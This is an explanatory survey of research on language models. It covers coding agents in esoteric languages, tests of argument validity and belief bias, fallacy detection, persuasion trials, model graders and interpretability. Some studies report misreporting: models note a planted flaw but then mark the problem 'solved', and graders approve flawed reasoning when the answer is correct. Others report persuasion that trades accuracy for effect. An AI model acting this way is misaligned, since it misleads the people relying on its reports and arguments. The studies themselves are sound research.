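- **Brainfuck** has eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them.
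- **Befunge-98** programs are grids of characters, and the computer reads them left, right, up or down depending on the arrows it meets.
- **Whitespace** uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, so its programs are invisible.
- **Unlambda** has no variables and builds everything by applying functions to other functions.
- **Shakespeare** programs are plays in which characters change each other's values by exchanging compliments and insults.

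In May 2026, GitHub had 684,596 projects labelled as Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare. The five rarer languages also have almost no commercial use, so AI companies have little reason to train models on them specifically.

The 80 problems range from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of them, and Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 each missed one per language. In the esoteric languages, GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the five models tested, solving nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98. The best scores in the other languages were 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and zero in Whitespace. All the problems solved in the esoteric languages were among the 20 easiest.

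The prompt included documentation for each language, but the models couldn't use tools. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The best results came from another version, in which a program ran the model's code, returned the errors and let the model try again up to five times.

The errors differed between languages. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge code was usually valid but often did the wrong thing, for instance because its position in memory was off by one cell. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its programs were invalid. Even when instructed to use only spaces, tabs and line breaks, models added visible text to their Whitespace programs, and the interpreter (the program that runs the code) rejected it.

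Sharma and Chopra think scarce training data is the most likely explanation for these results. They argue that difficulty alone can't explain them, because AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics problems and even some open ones. But the esoteric languages make easy problems hard for anyone, which weakens this argument. The Brainfuck code `[->+<]` adds one cell's number to the next cell by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the first and adding 1 to the second. But a program that adds two numbers from its input receives them as separate characters, and each cell can only hold values up to 255. To add 999 and 1, it has to store the digits separately, carry between them and convert the result back into characters, whereas Python can do the whole task in one line.

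Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could properly separate the effects of scarcity and difficulty. They suggest creating an artificial language and varying how much of it a model sees in training.

### The same problems with tools

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same 80 problems to coding agents. The agents had a command line and could run their code without limit. They worked through the problems in a fixed order and could keep any helpful files they made along the way. An agent had three submissions per problem and solved it only if one passed all six hidden tests. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

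The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved, along with the best results Sharma and Chopra had reported for two of the same models without tools.

| Model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without tools | 0 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 as an agent | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
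| GPT-5.4 mini as an agent | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 without tools | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 as an agent | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

GPT-5.4 went from solving a handful of problems to solving 319 out of 320. Across two further sessions per agent, no score varied by more than two problems. So the earlier scores did not measure what GPT-5.4 could do in these languages when it could test and build on its work. Tools alone were not enough, though, since Kimi K2.5 improved very little outside Whitespace.

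The results also suggest that scarcity is not a complete explanation. Brainfuck is by far the most common of these languages on GitHub, but it was the hardest or tied for hardest for five of the six agents. Shakespeare is the rarest, yet Sonnet 4.6 solved 56 problems in it and only 12 in Brainfuck.

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck and Befunge code, a technique called metaprogramming, though nothing in the instructions suggested it. Opus 4.6 wrote its solutions to the first three Brainfuck problems by hand. For the fourth, adding two integers, it submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then built a small Python library that tracked the position in memory, named cells and did arithmetic digit by digit. The library produced a program of 24,500 characters that passed every test, and Opus kept using it for later problems.

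Another recorded session, run under looser rules, shows how the parts accumulated. To find the least common multiple of two numbers, Opus planned to reuse its earlier code for greatest common divisors and multiplication:

lcm(a, b) = a ÷ gcd(a, b) × b

Opus divided before multiplying to keep the intermediate numbers small. When the arrangement of memory cells became unmanageable, it simplified the plan. Another problem was to check whether one string was a rotation of another, as "cdab" is of "abcd". The usual method searches for one string inside the other written twice, but searching is awkward in Brainfuck, so Opus tried each rotation in turn.

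This is recombination. It also involves finding and correcting errors, since the first program failed and the agent responded by changing its whole approach.

### What happened without the generators

Sharma and colleagues then required the two best agents to write the target code directly instead of generating it with a Python program. In Brainfuck, Opus solved 27 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. The agents did nearly as well when they had to write their generators in JavaScript instead of Python, so the choice of Python was not crucial. With Rust generators, GPT-5.4 still solved 79 problems and Opus solved 55.

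To enforce the ban, the researchers also took away the agents' command line, which may explain some of the drop. GPT-5.4 still solved 29 Brainfuck problems under the ban, compared with five in the earlier study. The two setups differ in several ways, but the result makes it unlikely that generators account for the whole improvement.

A further experiment examined why the weaker agents hadn't used the same method successfully. Some received written advice based on Opus's approach: write a generator, build reusable parts, test them, and fix the generator instead of patching its output. Others received this advice and working helper code, mostly from Opus, but no solutions. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems they solved.

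| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Giving the agents the strategy made hardly any difference. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the parts when they were provided but couldn't build them reliably, while Haiku couldn't put even the provided parts together. In Befunge-98, the helper code similarly raised the number of problems GPT-5.4 mini solved from 11 to 64 but left Haiku at 4. Attributing all these agents' work to familiar patterns doesn't by itself explain why the same advice and parts led to such different results.

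There was a similar split when the researchers varied how often an agent could run its code. Opus solved more problems with more runs, while Haiku stayed near the bottom even with no limit. An agent can use an error message only if it can work out what to change.

### Dependence on Python or sensible problem solving

A sceptic can point out that these agents are much better at Python than at Brainfuck, and that the best ones succeeded largely by turning Brainfuck problems into Python problems. When they couldn't do that, they failed on nearly two thirds of the problems. The sceptic would conclude that their ability depends on familiar languages, as QwQ's depended on `+` meaning addition. The problems were standard exercises that the models could already solve in Python, so only the language was unfamiliar.

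The opposing view is that writing a generator is the right way to do the job. Programmers rarely write processor instructions themselves; they write in a language people can read, and a compiler produces the instructions. A skilled programmer who needed 24,500 characters of Brainfuck would almost certainly generate them too, and few people would conclude that the programmer did not understand the problem.

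Both readings fit the scores, but the sceptical one overlooks that the agents had to follow the new language's rules to write a working generator, even though they wrote it in a familiar language. Python provides names, loops and functions, but nothing in it describes how Brainfuck's memory works. If Opus had misunderstood a Brainfuck command, its library would have produced faulty code in every program that used that command.

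Banning generators tests a narrower ability, keeping track of many small details without a tool to record them. The ban exposes a real weakness, similar to Gemini's trouble with the long random programs. This weakness would matter wherever an agent had to work in an unfamiliar notation and couldn't run code.

It is hard to say how a skilled person would compare with the models. One *EsoLang-Bench* author wrote working solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only an interpreter and the documentation that the models received, so the documentation was sufficient. But Sharma and Chopra give no human score and make no claim about how a typical programmer would do. A person who can run code freely is also more comparable to the agents than to the models without tools, which had at most five rounds of feedback.

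When the operators are swapped, a careful programmer could probably get the right answer for a 19-line program by crossing out each `+` and writing `-` above it. Mistakes wouldn't be surprising, since unconventional programs also mislead human experts. Hardly anyone would trace 794 lines of random code by hand without a mistake, so Gemini's 39% there is not obviously worse than a person's score would be.

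The esoteric languages may also not have been entirely new to the agents. Hobbyists have long written programs that translate other languages into Brainfuck, so the idea of a generator may well have been in the training data. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect that data for the strongest models and don't claim that the languages were completely new to those models. Written advice failed, which suggests that having seen the idea would not have been enough, but the best agents could also have seen useful code.

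GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 date from early 2026, and newer models have little room to improve on 319 out of 320. A harder test would need different problems or languages. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 unpublished problems every six months from November 2026, and possibly a new language each time. Sharma and colleagues propose inventing a language that no model could have seen before the test.

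## Tests of whether models argue validly or only plausibly

An interpreter showed whether each Brainfuck program worked, but arguments have no interpreter, so anyone testing them must first decide what counts as a good argument.

An argument can be valid, persuasive or familiar in form without being the other two. In the strict sense, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Few everyday arguments meet that standard. For the rest, the nearest equivalent is having good answers to the critical questions that go with their argument scheme. An argument is persuasive if it changes what people believe. It is familiar in form if readers recognise the scheme, whether or not the writer has used it properly.

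This argument is persuasive but invalid: "Harbury lowered its speed limit, and road deaths fell from twelve to six within a year, so the new limit saved six lives." The exact figures and familiar before-and-after comparison make it persuasive, but the deaths could have fallen for another reason, such as a bypass opening that year. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of a valid argument that is not persuasive: "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk." The conclusion would have to be true if both premises were, but nobody believes it.

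A model could learn familiar forms of argument from text without learning to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Most of the tests below try to separate these two abilities.

### A near-human score that came from word cues

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a test that gives the model a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions. The model has to pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

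BERT, an early language model, answered 77% of the questions correctly in its best run, while people without training averaged 80%. Niven and Kao were suspicious because the questions require knowledge about the world that BERT had no obvious way of supplying. They found that the word "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of the questions, and that picking that assumption was right in 61% of those cases. Other common words gave similar clues. BERT still scored up to 71% when it saw only the assumptions, without the claim or reason, and so had no argument to judge.

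Niven and Kao then added a copy of every question with the claim reversed. When the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the assumption without "not" becomes the correct one. Across the enlarged test, each word appears equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%, the same as guessing.

BERT had therefore learned surface patterns and nothing about the arguments. It was small by later standards and had only 1,210 training questions for this task, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But it shows that a model can get a near-human score entirely from clues the test's designers left in by accident.

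### Believable conclusions

People tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they believe. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models do the same. The researchers wrote new problems, so that the models could not have memorized the answers, and gave them to people and to models including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2.

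These two arguments show the kind of comparison involved:

- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.
- All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

They have the same structure, and both are invalid, but people accept the first much more readily. On problems like these, the models also tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. The larger models' answers also depended partly on the logic, while those of two of the other models depended mostly on content.

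A second task used four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a D has a 3 on its other side. Testing it requires turning over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule but nothing behind the 3 could. People usually choose the D but are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. They do better when the cards represent drinkers and the rule is a legal drinking age. Models also did better with realistic rules, and the large ones generally outperformed the human participants.

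Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied people's mistakes from the training text, or that favouring believable conclusions may help a model predict text, since most text describes believable things. The second explanation resembles McCoy and colleagues' prediction that models would favour probable answers in cipher tasks. Prompting large models to write out their reasoning sometimes reduced their tendency to favour believable conclusions.

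A year later, the best models had almost no such bias. Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The table shows accuracy when logic and belief support the same answer and when they conflict.

| Model | All syllogisms | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
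| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 82.0% | 35.2% |

The large gaps at the bottom of the table may have little to do with belief. Poddar and colleagues counted three quarters of the syllogisms as unbelievable, including those whose conclusions used nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons". By their totals, a program that always answered "incorrect" would score 78% where logic and belief agree and 26% where they conflict. It would seem to have a large belief bias even though it ignored what the syllogisms said. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, since it accepted only 16% of the valid syllogisms.

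This problem doesn't affect the top of the table, because a model that is right 99% of the time in both columns must be responding to the structure of the arguments. But it may not be working through each one. The standard syllogism has only 256 forms, and logic textbooks list the valid ones, so a model could identify the form and recall whether it is valid. That method wouldn't help much with an argument about speed limits.

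### Premises that cannot be true

Another way to test reasoning is to change a premise so that the problem no longer makes sense. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was solvable, and the other had a single changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible. The prompt included no warning that a problem might be flawed, but each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve".

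One problem describes a beam lying on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. Under the loads given, the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows that the same end has moved down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6 Astra calculated the lift, noted that it contradicted the gauge and answered "cannot solve". Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the gauge "directly confirms the left end remains in contact" with the bed, and based its solution on that. Its reply sounds like an engineer checking a result against a measurement, but its conclusion is wrong.

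GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, whereas Sonnet 5 rejected three and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Skill at solving problems does not fully explain the differences. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 ordinary problems in a separate set and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but Opus 4.8 rejected only seven of the impossible problems while GPT-5.5 rejected 28. Few rejections were lucky guesses, since the models named the planted flaw in 275 of 279 rejections, excluding those by one model that also often gave up on solvable problems.

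Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 impossible problems between them. They stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they then solved a corrected version of the problem and reported "solved". Software that read only the final status would miss the warning. When Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" as an option and asked for an explanation, three rejected significantly more impossible problems. Three also solved fewer of the valid ones. Some of the failures therefore came from how the models reported flaws they had noticed.

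Models have more trouble with false facts. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested questions that take a false claim for granted. When the wording strongly presupposed the claim, models with written reasoning still failed to challenge it 37% to 70% of the time. Reasoning improved their overall factual accuracy by only 2% to 11% on average. The researchers also read 240 responses in which two open models supported false claims, and found some uncertainty in the written reasoning of 57% of them. They suggest that models can more easily correct mistakes in mathematics or logic, where a wrong step leads to a contradiction. In the beam problem, a model can find the contradiction by calculating what the gauge should show, but a false claim about history may not conflict with anything else in the question.

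### Right answers with bad reasons

In the experiments on selective laziness, people were more critical of arguments they thought someone else had written. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found a different pattern in models: they were excellent at solving mathematics problems but much worse at judging solutions. The researchers took school and competition problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning without changing the final answer, by removing a necessary step, shuffling the steps, deleting a premise from the question or replacing the solution with a circular one. A grader who solves the problem and only checks that the answers match will approve all of these.

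All nine reasoning models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. OpenAI's o1 recognised only 25.2% of the damaged solutions as flawed, GPT-5 recognised 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, recognised 83.4%. The 195 human participants, who worked on an easier selection, solved 80.8% of the problems and recognised 74.5% of the damaged solutions.

Some of these cases are debatable. In one, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution appeals to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that he must have 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, and Sun and colleagues object that the model credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. But the solution mentions that 20 and its double add up to 60, which confirms the answer without deriving it, and a lenient teacher might accept that. Models did worst on solutions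 with a missing step, and people's accuracy on these was close to chance. The instructions said that such solutions were flawed, but part of the gap may reflect how strictly a grader applies the instructions.

A further experiment gives clearer evidence that models rely on the final answer. Sun and colleagues took damaged solutions that four open models had wrongly approved and increased the final answer by one, leaving the bad reasoning as it was. This reversed between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts, depending on the model. The reasoning was equally bad both times, so the models had approved many of the solutions because the answer was correct, which is similar to belief bias.

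Sun and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers regardless of the steps used to reach them, but they did not test this by training models in different ways. GPT-5 and Fable 5 both had extensive training in reasoning, yet their scores differ by more than 30 points, so the weakness varies among models trained to reason.

### Recognising a form and judging its use

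Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) argue in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* that most tests of fallacy detection don't show whether models can tell a misused argument scheme from a properly used one. An argument about climate change that cites a climatologist and one that cites a talk-show host both use the scheme of argument from expert opinion, but only the second is a fallacy. A fair test needs both kinds. In samples from four widely used tests, only three of 183 supposedly non-fallacious texts used a fallacy's scheme correctly. The rest were mostly bare opinions, off-topic remarks or arguments of other kinds. A detector could therefore score well on these tests by flagging every appeal to an expert, good or bad.

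Singh and colleagues used a language model to write the missing good arguments, and human judges agreed that 67 of 72 sampled arguments were valid. A small model trained to detect fallacies had wrongly flagged 16.6% of the original non-fallacious texts, and it flagged 58.9% of the new ones. As a control, the researchers produced careful arguments on the same topics with a different scheme. The detector labelled 85.9% of these with the fallacy matching the new scheme and 0.4% with the original fallacy. It had learned to recognise schemes but not to distinguish good uses of them from fallacious ones.

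Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, which had no special training for the task and answered without written reasoning, made the same kind of mistake. Sonnet 5 flagged 24.1% of the original texts and 37.6% of the new arguments as fallacious, while Haiku 4.5 flagged 53.9% and 66.6%. But when the prompt asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which fallacy it contained, both models flagged the new arguments less often than the original texts. Asking a model to name a fallacy may make it more likely to report one. These models' false alarms therefore depend a good deal on the question, although the labels they chose still followed the scheme.

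A fallacy can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and continued only if the model answered correctly and kept its answer when given a false claim with no supporting argument. They then presented up to three fallacious arguments for the wrong answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4 withstood all three appeals to authority only 39.2% of the time, compared with 74.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Both are older models, and larger models generally resisted better.

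However, the arguments also contained invented evidence, so a model that gave in may have reasoned properly from facts it could not check. Measuring the effect of the fallacy would require comparing each argument with a valid one based on the same invented facts.

Models also rely on familiar forms when they write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 requests from real users that had many possible good answers, and found that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give strikingly similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the results were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Agreement on a metaphor is better evidence of shared habits than agreement on a syllogism, where the models may give the same answer only because it is correct. Models asked for arguments about speed limits may similarly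 give the same stock points, and their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

### What persuades people

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received demographic information about the participant. When GPT-4 and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher with this version of GPT-4 than with a human (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

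It is less clear that the personal information made the difference. The original article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the information than without it, but the *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The estimated advantage is still large, at 48.7%, but the corrected p-value is 0.07. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, found that GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 21.3% compared with a human opponent, but this increase was not statistically significant.

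A much larger project suggests that personal information adds little to a model's persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Giving the model information about the participant increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average.

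What the model said mattered more. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to participants' moral values or drawing out their experiences worked less well than the basic prompt. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation with the facts-and-evidence prompt and fewer than ten with the others.

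The researchers also used language models and professional fact-checkers to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so participants had little time to check 25 claims.

Neither project measured validity. A valid argument can have a false premise, and 25 true claims can fail to support a conclusion. People could change their opinions because of good reasoning, bad reasoning or just the impression that the speaker is well informed. The trials show that models can produce arguments that change people's opinions. To find out whether validity contributes to this effect, researchers would have to give people two versions of the same argument, one with an invalid step, and compare the results.

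### Expert graders

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) reports a test with experienced criminal investigators, who should be harder to impress than non-experts. They graded defence arguments in 50 cases without knowing which of two AI systems had written them. Arguments from a system designed for legal defence averaged 4.42, compared with 2.87 for a general debating system. The legal defence system scored highest, 4.86, for keeping to the facts of the case, and the graders penalised any claim they could not trace to those facts.

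This is good evidence that a model's arguments can address the specifics of a particular case without relying on stock points. But the mark for "argument strength" combined persuasiveness with logical coherence, and another mark rewarded resemblance to a professional legal opinion, which is about familiar form. The graders compared two AI systems, so their scores don't show how either would compare with a defence lawyer.

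*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared models with a human expert and found that the models did about as well on every legal task except research. Claude 3, already an old model by then, often matched or exceeded the expert in drafting and legal reasoning. The models were weaker on tasks that required precise facts or specialised legal knowledge.

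*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the written part of the exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal. Both the examining committee and GPT-4o graded the papers. They gave broadly similar marks for style and language, but GPT-4o rated the logic and the use of legal provisions extremely highly, while the committee found many legal and logical weaknesses. GPT-4o had largely overlooked these, even though it was given the correct legal analysis to grade with. In any study that uses a model to grade arguments, the model may give an answer high marks because it reads like good legal writing.

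### Errors that running a program exposes

The wrong version of the booking function, which averages the nightly rates, returns 75 euros instead of 60, so a test that expects 60 catches it. Ignoring the bypass in the argument about Milton is the same sort of mistake, but it produces no wrong number. The paragraph still reads well, and a reader who doesn't know about the bypass can't find the error by reading more carefully.

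Running code is not a complete check either. With only the first booking, 2 nights for 200 euros, both versions of the function return 100, so a test that used a single booking would pass the wrong version. Some prose can also be checked, since a syllogism has a definite answer and a program can verify a mathematical argument once someone has written it as a formal proof. The important difference is therefore whether something outside the model can check the work, which is true of some code and some prose.

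This difference could affect performance in two ways. During training, reinforcement learning can reward a program that passes its tests, but no comparable test exists for an argument about speed limits. During use, a coding agent gets an error message and can try again, as the agents did with Brainfuck. An agent writing an essay might get another model's assessment, which could be as unreliable as GPT-4o's assessment of the Polish exam papers.

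Several results above fit this explanation. The best models are nearly perfect on syllogisms, and the newest ones catch contradictions in mechanics, but reasoning models are much worse at challenging false facts. They also solve problems better than they grade reasoning, as one would expect if training checked only the answers. However, these studies used different models and tasks, so other causes are possible. Models may lack the facts, or training may have taught them to go along with users. The gap between code and prose is also hard to measure fairly, because a hidden test fails a program for one mistake, while a human or AI grader may miss several in an essay.

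In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the benefits of checking from code to prose. They took programming contest problems, removed anything that looked like programming and rewrote them as everyday stories. Then they ran the original solutions with extra instructions that recorded intermediate results, and used these records to write step-by-step reasoning and to reward correct steps. Training with these rewards raised the average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B, from 58.9% to 62.7% on general reasoning tests and from 64.2% to 69.0% on mathematics.

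These gains are modest, but they support the idea that feedback from running programs can improve reasoning in ordinary language. The tests had definite answers, so the gains may not extend to arguments whose quality depends on weighing evidence or on a fact nobody has mentioned, such as the bypass.

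## What studies of model internals and training data show

In the rule-change and damaged-argument tests, researchers alter the question and infer from the answer how the model might have reached it. Block argued that the processing behind an answer also matters, and researchers can examine that processing in many language models. They can record the numbers a model computes while producing a token, change them mid-run, and sometimes search the training data for documents that influenced the output.

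### Three methods

When a transformer processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Probing tests whether the activations contain information about a particular quantity. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model keeps track of the running total of nights as it processes the `mean_price` function. The researcher runs the model on thousands of similar programs, records the activations at a chosen point, and trains a small separate program, the probe, to predict the total from them. If the probe's predictions are accurate for programs that weren't in its training data, the activations contain information about the total. But the model may never use that information, and the probe may have added up the total itself from activations that contained only the individual bookings.

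In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations and observe the output. They can set some activations to zero, shift them in a chosen direction, or replace them with activations recorded while the model processed a different text. If replacing the activations that represent a total with those from another program makes the model continue as though the other program's total were correct, the model was using those activations. Almost any change to the activations can spoil an answer, so a good experiment also tests a change of the same size in a random direction.

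Influence estimates concern the training data. An exact test would remove one document, train the model again and see how its answer changed, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. A common estimate is

influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

L is the finished model's training penalty on a text, and ∇L lists how that penalty changes with each weight. H describes how the average penalty curves as the weights change. A document gets a high score if adjusting the weights to predict it better would also make the answer more probable. These scores can indicate which documents contributed to an answer, but not what computation the model learned from them.

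### What models represent about programs

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model from scratch on programs for Karel, a simulated robot on an eight-by-eight grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each of the 500,000 training texts gave five starting grids, the grids that a program turned them into, and then the program, but none of the grids in between. The model learned only to predict the next token, and by the end it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of examples.

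Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it after each command the model wrote. A probe could score well because the model tracks the robot, or because the activations hold only a list of the commands so far and the probe has learned what each command does.

To distinguish between these explanations, they gave the commands new meanings. In one version, they swapped left and right. In another, they changed the meaning of every command, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They reran the model's programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original activations. If the activations encoded only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the real ones. The table gives the geometric mean of the accuracies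 on the three facts, in percent.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right exchanged | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, so some of the information the probes extracted must have come from the model. The drop was smallest for the most powerful probe, which could apparently compute a good deal on its own. The timing also suggests that the model was not just imitating how programs look. In the last quarter of training, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to over 90% and the probes' accuracy rose along with it, while the variety of the programs hardly changed.

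This is good evidence against the general claim that a system trained only on text can't represent what a program does. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, because the Karel programs had no loops or conditions. Jin and Rinard also didn't alter the activations to see whether the model would write a different program.

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) looked for comparable information about ordinary code in five open models. It used a list of eleven roles that variables play, such as stepping through a sequence, accumulating a total or keeping the best value so far. The variable `largest` in the earlier loop has this last role, even though it keeps the smallest number. Replacing variable names with neutral ones barely affected the probes, so the probes didn't depend mainly on names.

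In a harder test, the researchers edited 1,698 programs so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of cases, compared with 75% for a classifier that saw only the text of the code. But when used for yes-or-no classification, the probes still classified the variable as having its old role in about 70% of the edited programs. Interventions were less successful. Pushing the activations towards a role often made the model write code with that role, but frequently broke the program. When the new code passed its tests, the push had no clear advantage over a random one.

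Probes can also find information that a model fails to put into its answer. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) paired names with one-word tasks, added distracting words and asked which task belonged to one of the names. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, answered 32% of these questions correctly. When the researchers pushed its activations towards whatever answer a probe had read from them, the score rose to 75%. In one set of 271 wrong answers, this push corrected 174, while a random push corrected 21. A model that answers wrongly in a rule-change test may therefore still have registered the rule.

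### Steps that never appear in the text

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of it. This network is made of "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers traced which features activate which others to form hypotheses about the model's mechanisms, then tested each hypothesis by intervening in Claude itself.

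Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". The prompt hadn't changed, so a direct link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. Claude did also have a direct link, which operated alongside the two-step route, and both contributed to the answer "Austin".

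Scott Alexander's example of a method that nobody would guess from the training goal comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), another Anthropic study of the same model. Old emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of limited width. To predict the end of a line, a model has to work out whether the next word will fit. In one of the paper's examples, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and " aluminum." needs ten more, so the line must break. A person can see this at a glance, but Claude receives only tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains.

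Claude estimates how many characters are in the current line and how wide the earlier lines are. It compares the two to get the space remaining, then compares that space with the length of the likely next word. Its activations represent the character count as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions. Attention heads, which carry information between tokens, rotate this curve so that it almost lines up with a similar curve for the line width. The match is closest when the line is nearly full.

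Gurnee and colleagues showed that Claude used the count to predict line breaks. When they replaced the activations for one count with the average activations for another, Claude broke the line in a different place. Erasing the six-dimensional part had a large effect on its predictions of line breaks but not of other tokens.

The heads that count characters start by roughly estimating four characters for each token since the last line break, then correct for long and short words. After the early layers, a probe's reading of the count was typically off by about five characters. Several heads together give a more precise count than any one alone. An n-gram model has no comparable calculation, because the last few tokens don't show how long the line is.

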